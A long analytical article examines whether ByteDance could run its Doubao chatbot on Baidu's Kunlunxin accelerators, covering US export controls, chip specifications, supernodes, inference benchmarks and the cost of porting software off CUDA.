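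Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements. Within Southeast Asia, Technopolis News expects Nvidia to be most at risk of losing customers in the first four countries. It also cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would earn in a year at the rate of its brief H200 sales to China. Some of the loss would come from customers with no connection to China, but the estimate suggests that Chinese companies had been getting far more computing power from Nvidia chips abroad than from those both governments allowed into China.

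China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Why ByteDance still needs chips in China

Even without the new US rule, data centres abroad would suit training better than running Doubao. Engineers can train a model in Malaysia and send the finished parameters to China as a file. At 8 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The Biden administration created a separate export category for the parameters of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

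Serving Doubao's users from data centres abroad would mean continuously sending their messages out of China. Under the internet regulator's March 2024 rules, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a year. Doubao has hundreds of millions of users, and people often tell a chatbot about their health, work or family. ByteDance would need the regulator's approval for one of the largest such transfers in the country, and would depend on keeping it.

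Distance is less of a problem. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message from Beijing to Singapore and back, roughly 9,000 kilometres, takes at least 45 milliseconds. Real cable routes are longer, but someone waiting for a written answer would barely notice the delay, though it would matter more in a spoken conversation.

ByteDance therefore needs most of Doubao's inference chips to be in China. It can use the Nvidia chips it already owns there and any H200s that arrived before the halt. But as Doubao's traffic grows, most of the chips it adds will probably have to come from suppliers whose products don't need a US export licence.

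## Which Baidu chips could ByteDance have been considering?

Reuters' sources referred only to Kunlunxin chips in June 2026, and neither the denial nor the later coverage names a model. The two most plausible candidates are the P800, which Kunlunxin was already shipping in large numbers, and the M100, a newer chip for inference. Judging by what Kunlunxin could have delivered, the P800 seems more likely, because the M100 was still not ready for mass production in November.

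### The candidates in June 2026

The Southern Metropolis Daily, a Chinese newspaper, also had a source inside Kunlunxin. In June it reported that Tencent had become a customer and that ByteDance was considering the chips. The newspaper recalled that report in a November article, which 东方财富网 republished as *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). The passage does not make clear whether the Kunlunxin source also provided the information about ByteDance, and it does not name a chip model.

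The best argument for the P800 is that ByteDance could have got it quickly. Kunlunxin launched the chip in 2024. Yicai's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year* quotes Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, as saying that by November 2025 the P800 was handling the vast majority of Baidu's own inference. In May 2026, Shen said Baidu had delivered several clusters of 10,000 P800 cards since the start of 2025. A buyer in June could have ordered a chip that was already running a large chatbot and search service, and could reasonably have expected delivery within the year.

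The M100 would suit ByteDance better if it wanted the chips mostly for inference, as in the Iluvatar deal. But Kunlunxin had not yet put the M100 into mass production in June, so ByteDance would have had to wait for any order it placed then. Its engineers may still have tested early samples, since chip companies often give these to large customers months before a launch.

ByteDance is less likely to have been considering other Kunlunxin products. 快科技's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026) reports that the company is also developing a new P-series chip to compete with Huawei's Ascend 950, but gives no launch date. The M300 is due in 2027. Kunlunxin's older chips have too little memory to run a large language model economically.

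### From the first Kunlun chip to the P800

Baidu's early accelerators ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The company announced its first purpose-built chip, Kunlun, in 2018, and mass production began in 2020. Samsung made it with a 14-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower one generally means smaller transistors. The full-size card could do 260 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It had 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

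The second generation went into mass production in 2021 on a 7-nanometre process, according to a timeline in Caixin's *Baidu unveils ambitious AI chip roadmap* (2025). Its peak speed with 8-bit numbers was about the same as the first generation's, but it handled 16-bit numbers much faster. Kunlunxin replaced HBM with GDDR6, the cheaper memory used in gaming graphics cards. The cards had up to 32 gigabytes of GDDR6 and still read it at about 512 gigabytes per second.

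Both chips came out before ChatGPT, when Baidu mainly needed accelerators for search, speech and image recognition. An operator would need four second-generation cards just to hold a 100-billion-parameter language model at 8 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H20 reads its memory nearly eight times as fast as one of these cards does. ByteDance would have had little reason to buy either chip for Doubao in 2026.

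The P800, the third generation, suits language models much better than the second. It went back to HBM and has 96 gigabytes of it, three times as much memory as the largest second-generation card. Its 16-bit speed is 345 trillion operations per second, 2.7 times its predecessor's.

Baidu has also used the P800 for training, though ByteDance may have wanted it for inference. Baidu switched on a cluster of 10,000 cards in February 2025 and one of about 30,000 in April. It also used 5,000 cards to train a multimodal model, which can handle images or sound as well as text.

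### How the chips divide the work

Kunlun chips contain two main kinds of computing unit. Matrix units, which Baidu calls software-defined neural network engines, multiply large tables of numbers, and clusters of small programmable cores do the other calculations. Baidu calls the overall design XPU. Its engineers, led by Ouyang Jian, now Kunlunxin's chief executive, described both kinds of unit at the Hot Chips conference in 2020.

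Running a language model takes both the matrix units and the programmable cores. For each token, the matrix units multiply a list of numbers by a layer's parameters. The programmable cores can then rescale the results to keep them from growing too large, apply a simple function to each one, or turn scores into probabilities. After that, the matrix units start the next multiplication.

Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of the arithmetic. In a model that represents each token as 8,192 numbers, a standard layer has about 805 million parameters (12 × 8,192²) and needs 1.6 billion operations per token. Rescaling the 8,192 numbers takes only tens of thousands of operations. It therefore makes sense to give much of the chip to matrix units. They can do little else, but they need less area and electricity per multiplication than a general-purpose core.

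The programmable cores can still slow down the chip. For example, if they do 1 percent of the operations at a fiftieth of the matrix units' speed, they need 0.5 seconds for their share when the matrix units need 0.99 seconds for theirs. That is a third of the total time. Chip designers try to avoid this delay by having both kinds of unit work on different parts of the calculation at the same time.

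Programmable cores are useful because AI researchers often change the steps between multiplications, and programmers can write code for the new steps without waiting for a new chip. Nvidia's GPUs have a similar division between tensor cores, which multiply matrices, and more general cores. However, code written for Nvidia's cores has to be changed to run on Kunlunxin's, which makes switching harder.

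快科技 describes the P800 as an XPU chip too, so it probably keeps this division of work, though the proportions may have changed a lot since 2020. Little is known about the M100's internal design.

### What are the specifications?

The table compares the Kunlunxin chips with Nvidia's H20, which 快科技 describes as the M100's main point of comparison. For the first two generations, it gives figures for the main cards, the K200 and R200. "Not given" means press coverage leaves out the figure, though Kunlunxin may well have shared it with customers. "Not disclosed" means Baidu declined to give details when it presented the chip.

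| Chip | Release | Process | Arithmetic speed (operations per second) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Kunlun (K200) | 2020 | 14 nm | 260 trillion (8-bit) | 16 GB HBM | 512 GB/s | 150 W | Mainly inference |
| Second Kunlun (R200) | 2021 | 7 nm | 256 trillion (8-bit); 128 trillion (16-bit) | up to 32 GB GDDR6 | 512 GB/s | about 150 W | Training and inference |
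| P800 | 2024 | Not given | 345 trillion (16-bit) | 96 GB HBM | Not given | Not given | Training and inference |
| M100 | 2026 | Not given | Not given | HBM, slightly under 96 GB | Not given | Not given | Large-scale inference |
| M300 | Due in 2027 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Training and inference for very large multimodal models |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 4 nm class | 148 trillion (16-bit); 296 trillion (8-bit) | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 GB/s | 400 W | Inference, within US export limits |

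On paper, the P800 can do 16-bit arithmetic 2.3 times as fast as the H20, with the same amount of memory. By the US government's formula, the P800's total processing performance is at least 345 × 16 = 5,520, above the 2023 limit of 4,800. Exceeding the limit affects which foundries may make the chip, but it does not stop a Chinese company from selling it in China.

How useful this speed would be to ByteDance depends on the stage of inference. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's message together, so arithmetic speed matters most. Memory bandwidth matters most in the second stage, decode, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every token of the answer. A Kunlunxin executive said at Baidu's conference in November 2026 that the two stages need different things from a chip, according to 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026).

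The P800's arithmetic speed therefore looks promising for prefill, but its decoding speed can't be estimated without a reliable bandwidth figure. Even less is known about the M100. Comparing it with the H20 indicates which buyers Kunlunxin has in mind, and perhaps roughly how much memory they can expect, but it isn't a test result. Since Kunlunxin promotes the M100 mainly as good value, it may well be slower than the P800 in some respects.

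### Was the M100 on sale in 2026?

Within a week, Baidu made two statements about the M100 that are hard to reconcile. On 12 November 2026, it announced that the chip had gone on the market on schedule. On 16 November, it said in its third-quarter results that the M100 should be ready for mass production before the end of the year, according to 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

Both could be accurate if Kunlunxin was taking orders or delivering small batches. The results are probably the better guide to when a large customer could get the chip, because Baidu has more to lose from a misleading statement to investors than from an optimistic one at a product event. They also fit KrASIA's August article *Baidu's AI revenue share holds at 50%*, which reported that Kunlunxin had brought three generations of chips to market and still listed the M100 among its plans.

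배 wrote in an early August profile that the M100 had reportedly entered commercial mass production and that the public had first seen it early in the year. Baidu's results contradict both claims, since they date the first public showing to July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. An order of tens of thousands of M100s in June would probably have been delivered in 2027.

In September, the M100 was added to an official Chinese list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable. This removes an obstacle to selling it to government offices and state-owned companies that are replacing foreign technology. The listing probably matters less to ByteDance, a private company. However, 快科技 also reports that the M100 relies entirely on a Chinese supply chain, which could reassure any buyer worried about US controls.

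### The Tianchi supernodes

ByteDance could have bought individual accelerator cards, servers or a much larger system called a supernode, in which fast connections let software use many cards almost as one machine. Kunlunxin's Tianchi 256 supernode links up to 256 cards, and its Tianchi 512 links up to 512.

Linking cards lets them share the work of reading a model's parameters. With the H20's bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, two cards need at least 12.5 milliseconds per token to read a 100-gigabyte model, while eight need about 3.1. But the cards also have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. These exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds per token if each takes 10 microseconds. If each takes 50, they add 8 milliseconds, which cancels most of the gain from using eight cards instead of two.

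An ordinary server holds eight cards joined by fast connections. A supernode extends such connections to hundreds of cards. This helps most with very large models. Many of these consist of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. An operator can spread the experts over the whole supernode, so that each card stores fewer parameters and has more memory left for users' conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from many users at once and can process them together, reading its parameters only once. But the cards then have to pass tokens to one another at nearly every layer, which would be slow over an ordinary network.

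Chinese chip companies say customers increasingly need such systems. Dong Longfei, an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads, told the China Securities Journal that models were growing from hundreds of billions of parameters to several trillion, and the text they can take in at once from 256,000 tokens to a million or more. Dong said a single task could therefore occupy hundreds or even thousands of cards. Moore Threads sells supernodes, but the trend Dong describes is real. The same article, 杨 (2026), *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reports that nearly every maker of computing hardware at the July conference showed a supernode.

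Huawei's system is much more powerful than the Tianchi 256. It links 1,024 Ascend 950 cards and can do 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. A Tianchi 256 made of P800s can do about 0.09 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. If the P800 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, as most accelerators are, the Tianchi 256 would reach perhaps 0.18 × 10¹⁸, less than a fifth of Huawei's figure, with a quarter as many cards.

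Baidu appears to have at least partly kept to its schedule for the Tianchi 256. It switched on the first one in April, according to 快科技, although TrendForce's *Baidu Chip Unit Kunlunxin Reportedly Launches STAR Market IPO Process* (2026) still listed both supernodes as planned for 2026 in early May. The system used P800 cards and had 25 percent higher throughput and 50 percent higher inference efficiency than the previous generation. Neither term was defined. The comparison is presumably per card, because Baidu's earlier supernodes had only 32 or 64 cards, and a system with at least four times as many should increase total throughput by much more than 25 percent.

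It is less certain whether any customer received a Tianchi 256 in 2026. After the April test, GMT8 Press' *Baidu Q1 Results Highlight AI Growth* still described the launch as upcoming. In July, Baidu exhibited P800 systems with up to 256 cards. In November, Shen said Baidu had sold more than 30 Kunlunxin clusters, but did not say how large they were. Some may have included Tianchi supernodes.

The Tianchi 512 seems to be further behind. Coverage of the July exhibition mentions systems of up to 256 cards, and the November reports refer to the 512-card version only as something Baidu had announced earlier. TrendForce had cited a claim that a single Tianchi 512 could train a model with a trillion parameters. It plausibly has enough memory, though that doesn't show how long the training would take. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a model of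 this size, and 512 P800s have about 49 terabytes.

None of this would have stopped ByteDance from using P800s for Doubao, since ordinary eight-card servers can handle many chatbot requests. A delay to the supernodes would matter more if ByteDance wanted to run its largest models on Kunlunxin chips.

### The roadmap of November 2026

Baidu updated its plans on 12 November 2026 at Baidu World, its annual conference. The table compares the updated plans with those it presented at the same event a year earlier. The chip dates in the earlier plans come from Fan (2025), *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips*, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 14)* (2025).

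| Product | Plan in November 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M100 | Early 2026 | "On the market"; mass production possible by the end of 2026 |
| M300 | Early 2027 | 2027 |
| N-series chips | 2029 | Several by 2028 |
| Tianchi 256 | 2026 | Running since April; deliveries to customers unclear |
| Tianchi 512 | 2026 | No reported launch |
| Supernode with about 1,000 cards | 2028 | 2027 |

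The M100 was on schedule only if it was due at any time in 2026. Some reports from 2025 did give just the year, but going by the date in Fan's article, mass production will start most of a year late. The M300's date also no longer includes "early", which may mean that Baidu expects a delay there too, or just that the reports are less exact.

Meanwhile, Baidu brought forward the products furthest from completion. The N-series chips, which use a new architecture, moved up by a year. This fills a gap in 2028, for which Baidu had listed no new chip despite promising new products every year for five years. The large supernode also moved up by a year, probably because of competition. Huawei had already shown its own 1,024-card system, and Alibaba and several other Chinese companies announced new supernodes during 2026. Given how late the M100 is, the new dates are better read as targets than as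 dates a buyer could plan around.

Baidu gave far more detail about the new supernode, the Tianchi 1024, than about its chips. It consists of eight cabinets with 128 chips each, and a person familiar with the product told the Southern Metropolis Daily that these would be M300s. The cabinets exchange data over optical fibre because electrical signals in copper cables fade within a few metres at the speeds involved. Baidu claims the supernode has three times the connection bandwidth and inference performance of the previous generation, and 2.5 times the training performance. Baidu had not set a price.

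Baidu also says one Tianchi 1024 can train a model with 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, this would take 80 terabytes of memory, or about 78 gigabytes for each of the 1,024 chips, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to store. The M300 therefore probably has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, the same as the P800, unless Baidu plans to store some of this data in fewer bytes or outside the accelerators.

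## How well would these chips run a chatbot, and what would switching cost?

Baidu's P800 can run a large chatbot, since it already runs most of Baidu's own inference. In the one direct comparison with Nvidia's H20 that Baidu seems to have published, the P800 produced up to 80 percent as much output. Baidu's engineers can move a popular open model to the chip in a few days. ByteDance would probably need longer for Doubao's models, and would have to repeat part of the work whenever it changed their design. There is no comparable evidence for the M100.

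### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The speed of reading the prompt (prefill) depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, while the speed of writing the answer (decode) depends mostly on memory bandwidth. For example, suppose a model has 37 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 37 gigabytes in all, and runs on hardware that can read 2 terabytes per second from memory and do 300 trillion operations per second.

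During prefill, the chip needs to read the parameters only once, which takes 18.5 milliseconds. A 1,000-token prompt requires 74 trillion operations, at two per parameter per token, and these take about 250 milliseconds.

During decode, the chip reads all 37 gigabytes again for each token, since each one depends on the one before. This limits its speed for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token = 2,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 54

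The arithmetic for one token takes a quarter of a millisecond, so the multiplying circuits are idle almost 99 percent of the time. Doubling their speed would hardly help this user. Either doubling the memory bandwidth or storing each parameter in 4 bits would raise the limit to 108 tokens per second.

Real systems fall short of this limit because they also spend time starting each calculation and moving data. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a test in which an AMD accelerator, running an 8-billion-parameter model for one user, took 5.8 times as long to generate each token as to read the parameters once. The test program was plain, and the server's central processor couldn't send instructions to the accelerator fast enough. Good serving software reduces this delay.

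### Why operators serve many users together

Once the chip has read a parameter, it can use that parameter to compute the next token for several users. In the example, ten users would together get up to 540 tokens per second, with little delay to any of them. Total output keeps rising as users are added until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at about 75 users and 4,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, each extra user slows down the others.

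Memory often runs out first. The software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, called the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. *Qianfan-VL* (Dong, Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter Baidu model with 80 layers, each of which stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes about 328 kilobytes per token, or 10.7 gigabytes for a conversation of the maximum 32,000 tokens. Eight P800s have 768 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which leaves room for at most 58 such conversations. The cards also have to read each user's cache separately for every new token.

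Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so at 8 bits it has the same limit of 54 tokens per second. But the operator has to keep all the parameters in memory, and their 671 gigabytes alone nearly fill seven P800s. Different users' tokens also go to different experts, so serving users together saves less memory reading until there are very many users. The model therefore needs several cards with fast links between them.

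### Inference tests on the P800

The most detailed public tests come from Baidu's cloud division and from vLLM-Kunlun, an open-source project that adapts the serving program vLLM to Kunlunxin's chips. Baidu hosts the project and Kunlunxin supplies its hardware, so neither set of tests is independent. Neither includes another company's chip.

vLLM-Kunlun's *vLLM server performance* contains a sample test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on one card. It doesn't name the chip, but vLLM-Kunlun's *Quickstart* lists the P800 as the only supported device. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Deploying Qwen3 on Kunlun P800*, from early 2026, covers the same model and a larger one, Qwen3-32B. All the tests in the table used prompts of about 1,000 tokens, answers of up to about 1,000 and 16-bit numbers.

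| Model | Cards | Simultaneous requests | Answer tokens per second, all users | Per card | Average wait for first token | Typical time per further token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (vLLM-Kunlun) | 1 | 1 | 63 | 63 | 0.1 s | 16 ms |
| Qwen3-8B (vLLM-Kunlun) | 1 | 10 | 541 | 541 | 0.5 s | 18 ms |
| Qwen3-8B (Baidu cloud) | 1 | up to 48 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1.6 s | 24 ms |
| Qwen3-32B (Baidu cloud) | 2 | up to 48 | 823 | 412 | 4.2 s | 47 ms |
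| Qwen3-32B (Baidu cloud) | 8 | up to 48 | 1,185 | 148 | 1.8 s | 34 ms |

The single-user figure of 63 tokens per second comes from the measured time of 16.2 seconds for 1,024 tokens. The test's summary lists 70, which doesn't match that time.

The P800 produces more tokens in total when it serves users together, much as the theory predicts. Ten users together received 8.6 times as many tokens as one, and each waited only slightly longer per token. Even the slowest setup gave each user about 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. But that speed would feel slow with a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it shows an answer. Writing 5,000 tokens would take more than four minutes.

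The single-user test also gives a minimum for the P800's memory bandwidth, for which there seems to be no reliable public figure. To run Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, the card has to read about 15 gigabytes from memory per token. It did this in just under 16 milliseconds, so its bandwidth is at least 0.96 terabytes per second. At that rate, it could produce 26 tokens per second in the 37-gigabyte example. The true bandwidth is probably much higher, because some of the 16 milliseconds would have gone to other work.

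Adding cards helped much less. With Qwen3-32B, going from two cards to eight produced only 1.4 times as many tokens. Reading an eighth of the parameters should take each card no more than about 9 milliseconds, but each token took 34 milliseconds. The remaining time presumably went to exchanging results between cards, reading the KV cache and starting calculations. Baidu's post presents the result as evidence that the P800 scales well, which seems generous. The test does understate what eight cards can do, because 48 requests don't keep them busy. An operator who cared mainly about total output would run four copies of the model on two cards each.

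ByteDance would need many of these cards. In Baidu's test of Qwen3-8B, one P800 processed 3,428 tokens per second, including both prompts and answers. At that rate, 50,000 cards would process about 15 trillion tokens a day, or 8 percent of the 180 trillion that ByteDance reported for its Doubao models in June 2026. Better tuning and reusing repeated prompts would raise that share, but ByteDance's main models are probably much larger than Qwen3-8B, which would lower it.

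### How does the P800 compare with other chips?

Baidu's engineers compared the P800 with Nvidia's H20 for a vLLM-Kunlun meeting in March 2026. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Unlocks Peak LLM Performance on Kunlun XPU*, the P800 reached up to 80 percent of the H20's output for most numbers of simultaneous requests. The published summary omits the model and number format used, and it misprints the H20's name as "Baidu H20".

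At 80 percent, an operator needs five P800s to replace four H20s. "Up to" suggests that the P800 often did worse. The P800 has 2.3 times the H20's arithmetic speed at 16 bits, so either its memory is slower or its software makes poorer use of the hardware. The P800 may not save electricity either. A status screen in Baidu's setup guide for its ERNIE models shows a power limit of 400 watts per P800, the same as the H20's, though actual consumption could differ.

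Baidu had reason to present its chip well, so a result below the H20's is fairly believable. BestHub's *Accelerate LLM Deployment on Baidu Kunlun XPU with the Open‑Source vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* states that the P800 matches leading accelerators. That is hard to reconcile with the H20 comparison, because the H20 was itself a weakened chip. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) describes the P800's computing power as similar to that of Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. This analysis is based on the chip's layout, so it compares specifications and doesn't predict how fast a chatbot would run.

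No public tests appear to allow a fair comparison with Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), on serving software used by the retailer JD.com, includes Qwen3 results on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. However, the team fixed the prompts and answers at 2,048 tokens and allowed at most 50 milliseconds per token, whereas Baidu fixed the number of requests. Huawei's results also depended heavily on the software. The team left one common serving program out of its comparison of DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C because it was too slow to meet the time limit.

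Software makes a large difference on the P800 too. Baidu's engineers doubled the chip's output by recording sequences of calculations in advance, so that the central processor no longer had to start each calculation separately. The 80 percent figure could have risen or fallen since March, because programmers keep improving the software for both the P800 and Nvidia's chips.

### Training runs on Kunlunxin chips

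In April 2025, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 P800 chips. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said the cluster could train models like DeepSeek's, with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let a thousand customers adapt smaller models at the same time, according to Samaa TV. The announcement included no measured speed.

The training of the Qianfan-VL models is much better documented. Dong and colleagues, who work in Baidu's cloud division, trained three models that read images and text, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran a single job on more than 5,000 P800s and trained on about 3 trillion tokens. They report a scaling efficiency above 90 percent, meaning that the cluster reached over 90 percent of the speed expected from scaling up a smaller group of cards in proportion.

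That is a good result for the links and the software, but it is weak evidence of each card's speed, since slow cards can also scale well. Total training time would help show how fast the cards are, but the paper's account of the cluster doesn't include it. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 5,000 P800s would need about three weeks to train the 70-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, part of the efficiency comes from separate circuits for communication and matrix multiplication, which let cards exchange data while they calculate. This could also help with inference on several cards.

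The team built its language models from the trained parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The 70-billion-parameter model then did about as well as similar open models at reading documents, scoring 94.75 percent on the DocVQA test against 95.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It was clearly weaker on MMMU, a test of broader knowledge, where it scored 58 percent against 66. These scores depend mostly on the data and the method, but they show chip buyers that P800s can get through a long training job without damaging the model.

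In May 2026 Baidu announced a larger run, according to Coinlive, a news aggregator. It said it had trained an important version of Ernie 5.1 on Kunlunxin chips, with an "effective training rate" of 97 percent and scaling above 85 percent on clusters of 10,000 cards. The first figure usually means the share of time a cluster spends making progress rather than recovering from faults. By that definition, a cluster at 97 percent loses about 43 minutes a day. However, i-SCOOP reports that Baidu derived Ernie 5.1 from Ernie 5.0 by selecting part of the larger model, so this run was probably much smaller than one that trains a leading model from scratch.

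ByteDance was reportedly interested in using the chips for inference. The reliability information in these reports is the most useful for that purpose, because a chatbot also needs thousands of cards to run for weeks with few faults.

### Moving a service off CUDA

ByteDance can copy a model's parameters to a P800 server as ordinary files. Adapting the software that uses them is harder, because programmers wrote most of it for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. vLLM-Kunlun, first released in December 2025, handles much of this adaptation for open models, and its documentation gives a fairly good idea of the work involved.

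**Operations.** Engineers first check that the chip's software supports every calculation the model needs, at the sizes it needs. The November 2026 change log in vLLM-Kunlun's *vLLM Kunlun* records a problem with Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Two of the P800's operations for choosing experts worked only with 512 experts or fewer. Above that number, one of them returned an error code without writing any results, so the next step read whatever was already in memory. The programmers wrote slower general-purpose replacements and checked that they gave identical results at 512 experts.

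Kernels are the small programs that run on the accelerator. According to the project's manual for adding new models, engineers have to replace every part that calls a CUDA kernel, including attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and the choice of the next token. They can keep parts written in plain PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. For a model that vLLM already supports, this may mean changing a few lines. A new design can require new kernels, and models that handle images take the most work, according to the manual.

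**Number formats.** The manual recommends 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). It lists only partial support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that many recent models use, so an FP8 model may need to be converted and checked again. It also warns of a fault that doubles memory use with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Baidu measured a speed-up of up to 5.45 times when it switched one model from bfloat16 to INT8. Halving the size of the numbers should only about double the speed, so the bfloat16 version was probably running badly.

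The serving software, vLLM, groups users' requests and manages their KV caches. The manual's sample command for DeepSeek-V3 on eight P800s allows only four requests at a time and turns off prefix caching, which saves work when many prompts begin with the same text. Prefix caching helps chatbots a lot because their conversations usually start with the same hidden instructions. These are sample settings, not fixed limits, and the Kimi K3 port later added prefix caching.

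**Accuracy.** Engineers then compare the results with those from a GPU. When Baidu's team moved Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to the P800, 99.57 percent of the intermediate results matched, according to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Brings CUDA‑Like Inference to Kunlun XPU*. The team traced the remaining difference to a faulty operation near the end of the model, where the model calculates scores for the next token. An error there can change which token the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice, so a high overall match doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

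Some faults appear only under real traffic. In the Kimi K3 service, which ran on six servers, the whole engine crashed if users cancelled requests just as a data transfer finished. After fixing the fault, the programmers recreated the same timing 33 times without a crash. ByteDance would also have to connect the cards to its own systems for monitoring, restarting and replacing machines.

A move to Huawei's chips shows what can go wrong for a customer without the chipmaker's engineers at hand. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two DeepSeek-based services on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The services needed 12 changes to Huawei's version of vLLM. One fault corrupted the answers without any error message, and others stopped the service under sustained load. Yu also had to switch off some features that increase speed. The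 image-reading model still scored at least as well as the original on standard tests. Kunlunxin's software may be better or worse than Huawei's, but Huawei's is among the most mature Chinese alternatives to CUDA, so a buyer could reasonably expect similar trouble.

### What does "CUDA-like" mean?

The Chinese trade press, quoted by TrendForce, calls Kunlunxin's software a "CUDA-like ecosystem". The vLLM-Kunlun plug-in identifies the P800 to other software as a CUDA device, so PyTorch commands for tasks such as managing memory work under the same names, and vLLM follows the code paths written for Nvidia's chips. Engineers can keep most of their higher-level code and the tools they already know.

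The chip itself differs from Nvidia's, so a P800 can't run a kernel compiled with Nvidia's tools, and code that does work may still be slow. In the Qwen 3.5 port, one operation kept copying data back to the central processor, and the accelerator had to wait each time. Another cleared parts of memory in a way that was inefficient on the P800. Replacing the second operation alone cut the wait for the first token by more than 20 percent with prompts of 4,000 tokens.

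Kunlunxin's engineers made these repairs quickly, fixing the faulty operation in Qwen 3.5 within a day and writing new operations for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash within two. Baidu also had Zhipu's GLM-5 running on the P800 on the day the model was released, according to Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin*. But these models are open, so anyone can study their designs. vLLM-Kunlun also includes code for ByteDance's open Seed-OSS models, though this doesn't show that ByteDance uses the chips. For the unpublished models behind Doubao, ByteDance would have to write any missing kernels itself or tell a competitor's engineers what it needed.

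The M100 may require some of this work again. In November 2026, the project still listed only the P800 as supported hardware, although Baidu plans to add newer chips.

### Why would ByteDance test before ordering?

Porting costs roughly the same for a thousand chips as for fifty thousand. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 engineers spend a year on it at 1.5 million yuan each. The total of 75 million yuan comes to 1,500 yuan per chip on an order of 50,000, but 75,000 on an order of 1,000. For comparison, Huatai's estimate for an Iluvatar inference chip was 12,000 yuan. So a buyer of ByteDance's size can afford a switch that would make no sense for a small company. Some of the cost recurs because new models bring new operations.

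A wrong estimate of performance could cost ByteDance more than porting its software. If each chip did 20 percent less work than expected, ByteDance would need 62,500 of them to do the work of 50,000, along with more servers, space and electricity. Published tests can't rule this out, because they use small open models and random text. The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) notes that a buyer this large tends to expose whatever a chip cannot yet do. ByteDance would want to test the chips with its own models first, probably by replaying recorded traffic on a few servers and then sending those servers a small share of live requests.

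ByteDance's own tool for comparing accelerators, the *ByteMLPerf Benchmark Tool*, measures speed, accuracy, how many models a chip's software can handle, and how easy its compiler is to use. Kunlunxin isn't on the public list of participating chipmakers. Huawei and Cambricon aren't on it either, though both already supply ByteDance, so the list doesn't show which chips the company has tested privately.

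## How did Baidu come to sell its chips to outside customers?

Baidu let its chip unit, Kunlunxin, raise money from other investors in 2021, and Kunlunxin later sold chips to banks, state-owned companies and at least one other internet group. Outside customers probably provided between 40 percent and a little over half of its revenue in 2025. No audited figure appears to be public, because Kunlunxin has not yet published a prospectus. It has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, but Baidu still gave no listing date in mid-November 2026.

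### From department to separate company

Kunlunxin completed its first independent financing and split off from Baidu in April 2021, according to 降噪NoNoise's *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (2026), a Chinese business column. TechNode's *Baidu weighs spin off and separate listing of Kunlunxin chip unit* (2025) reports a valuation of about 13 billion yuan ($1.84 billion) at the time.

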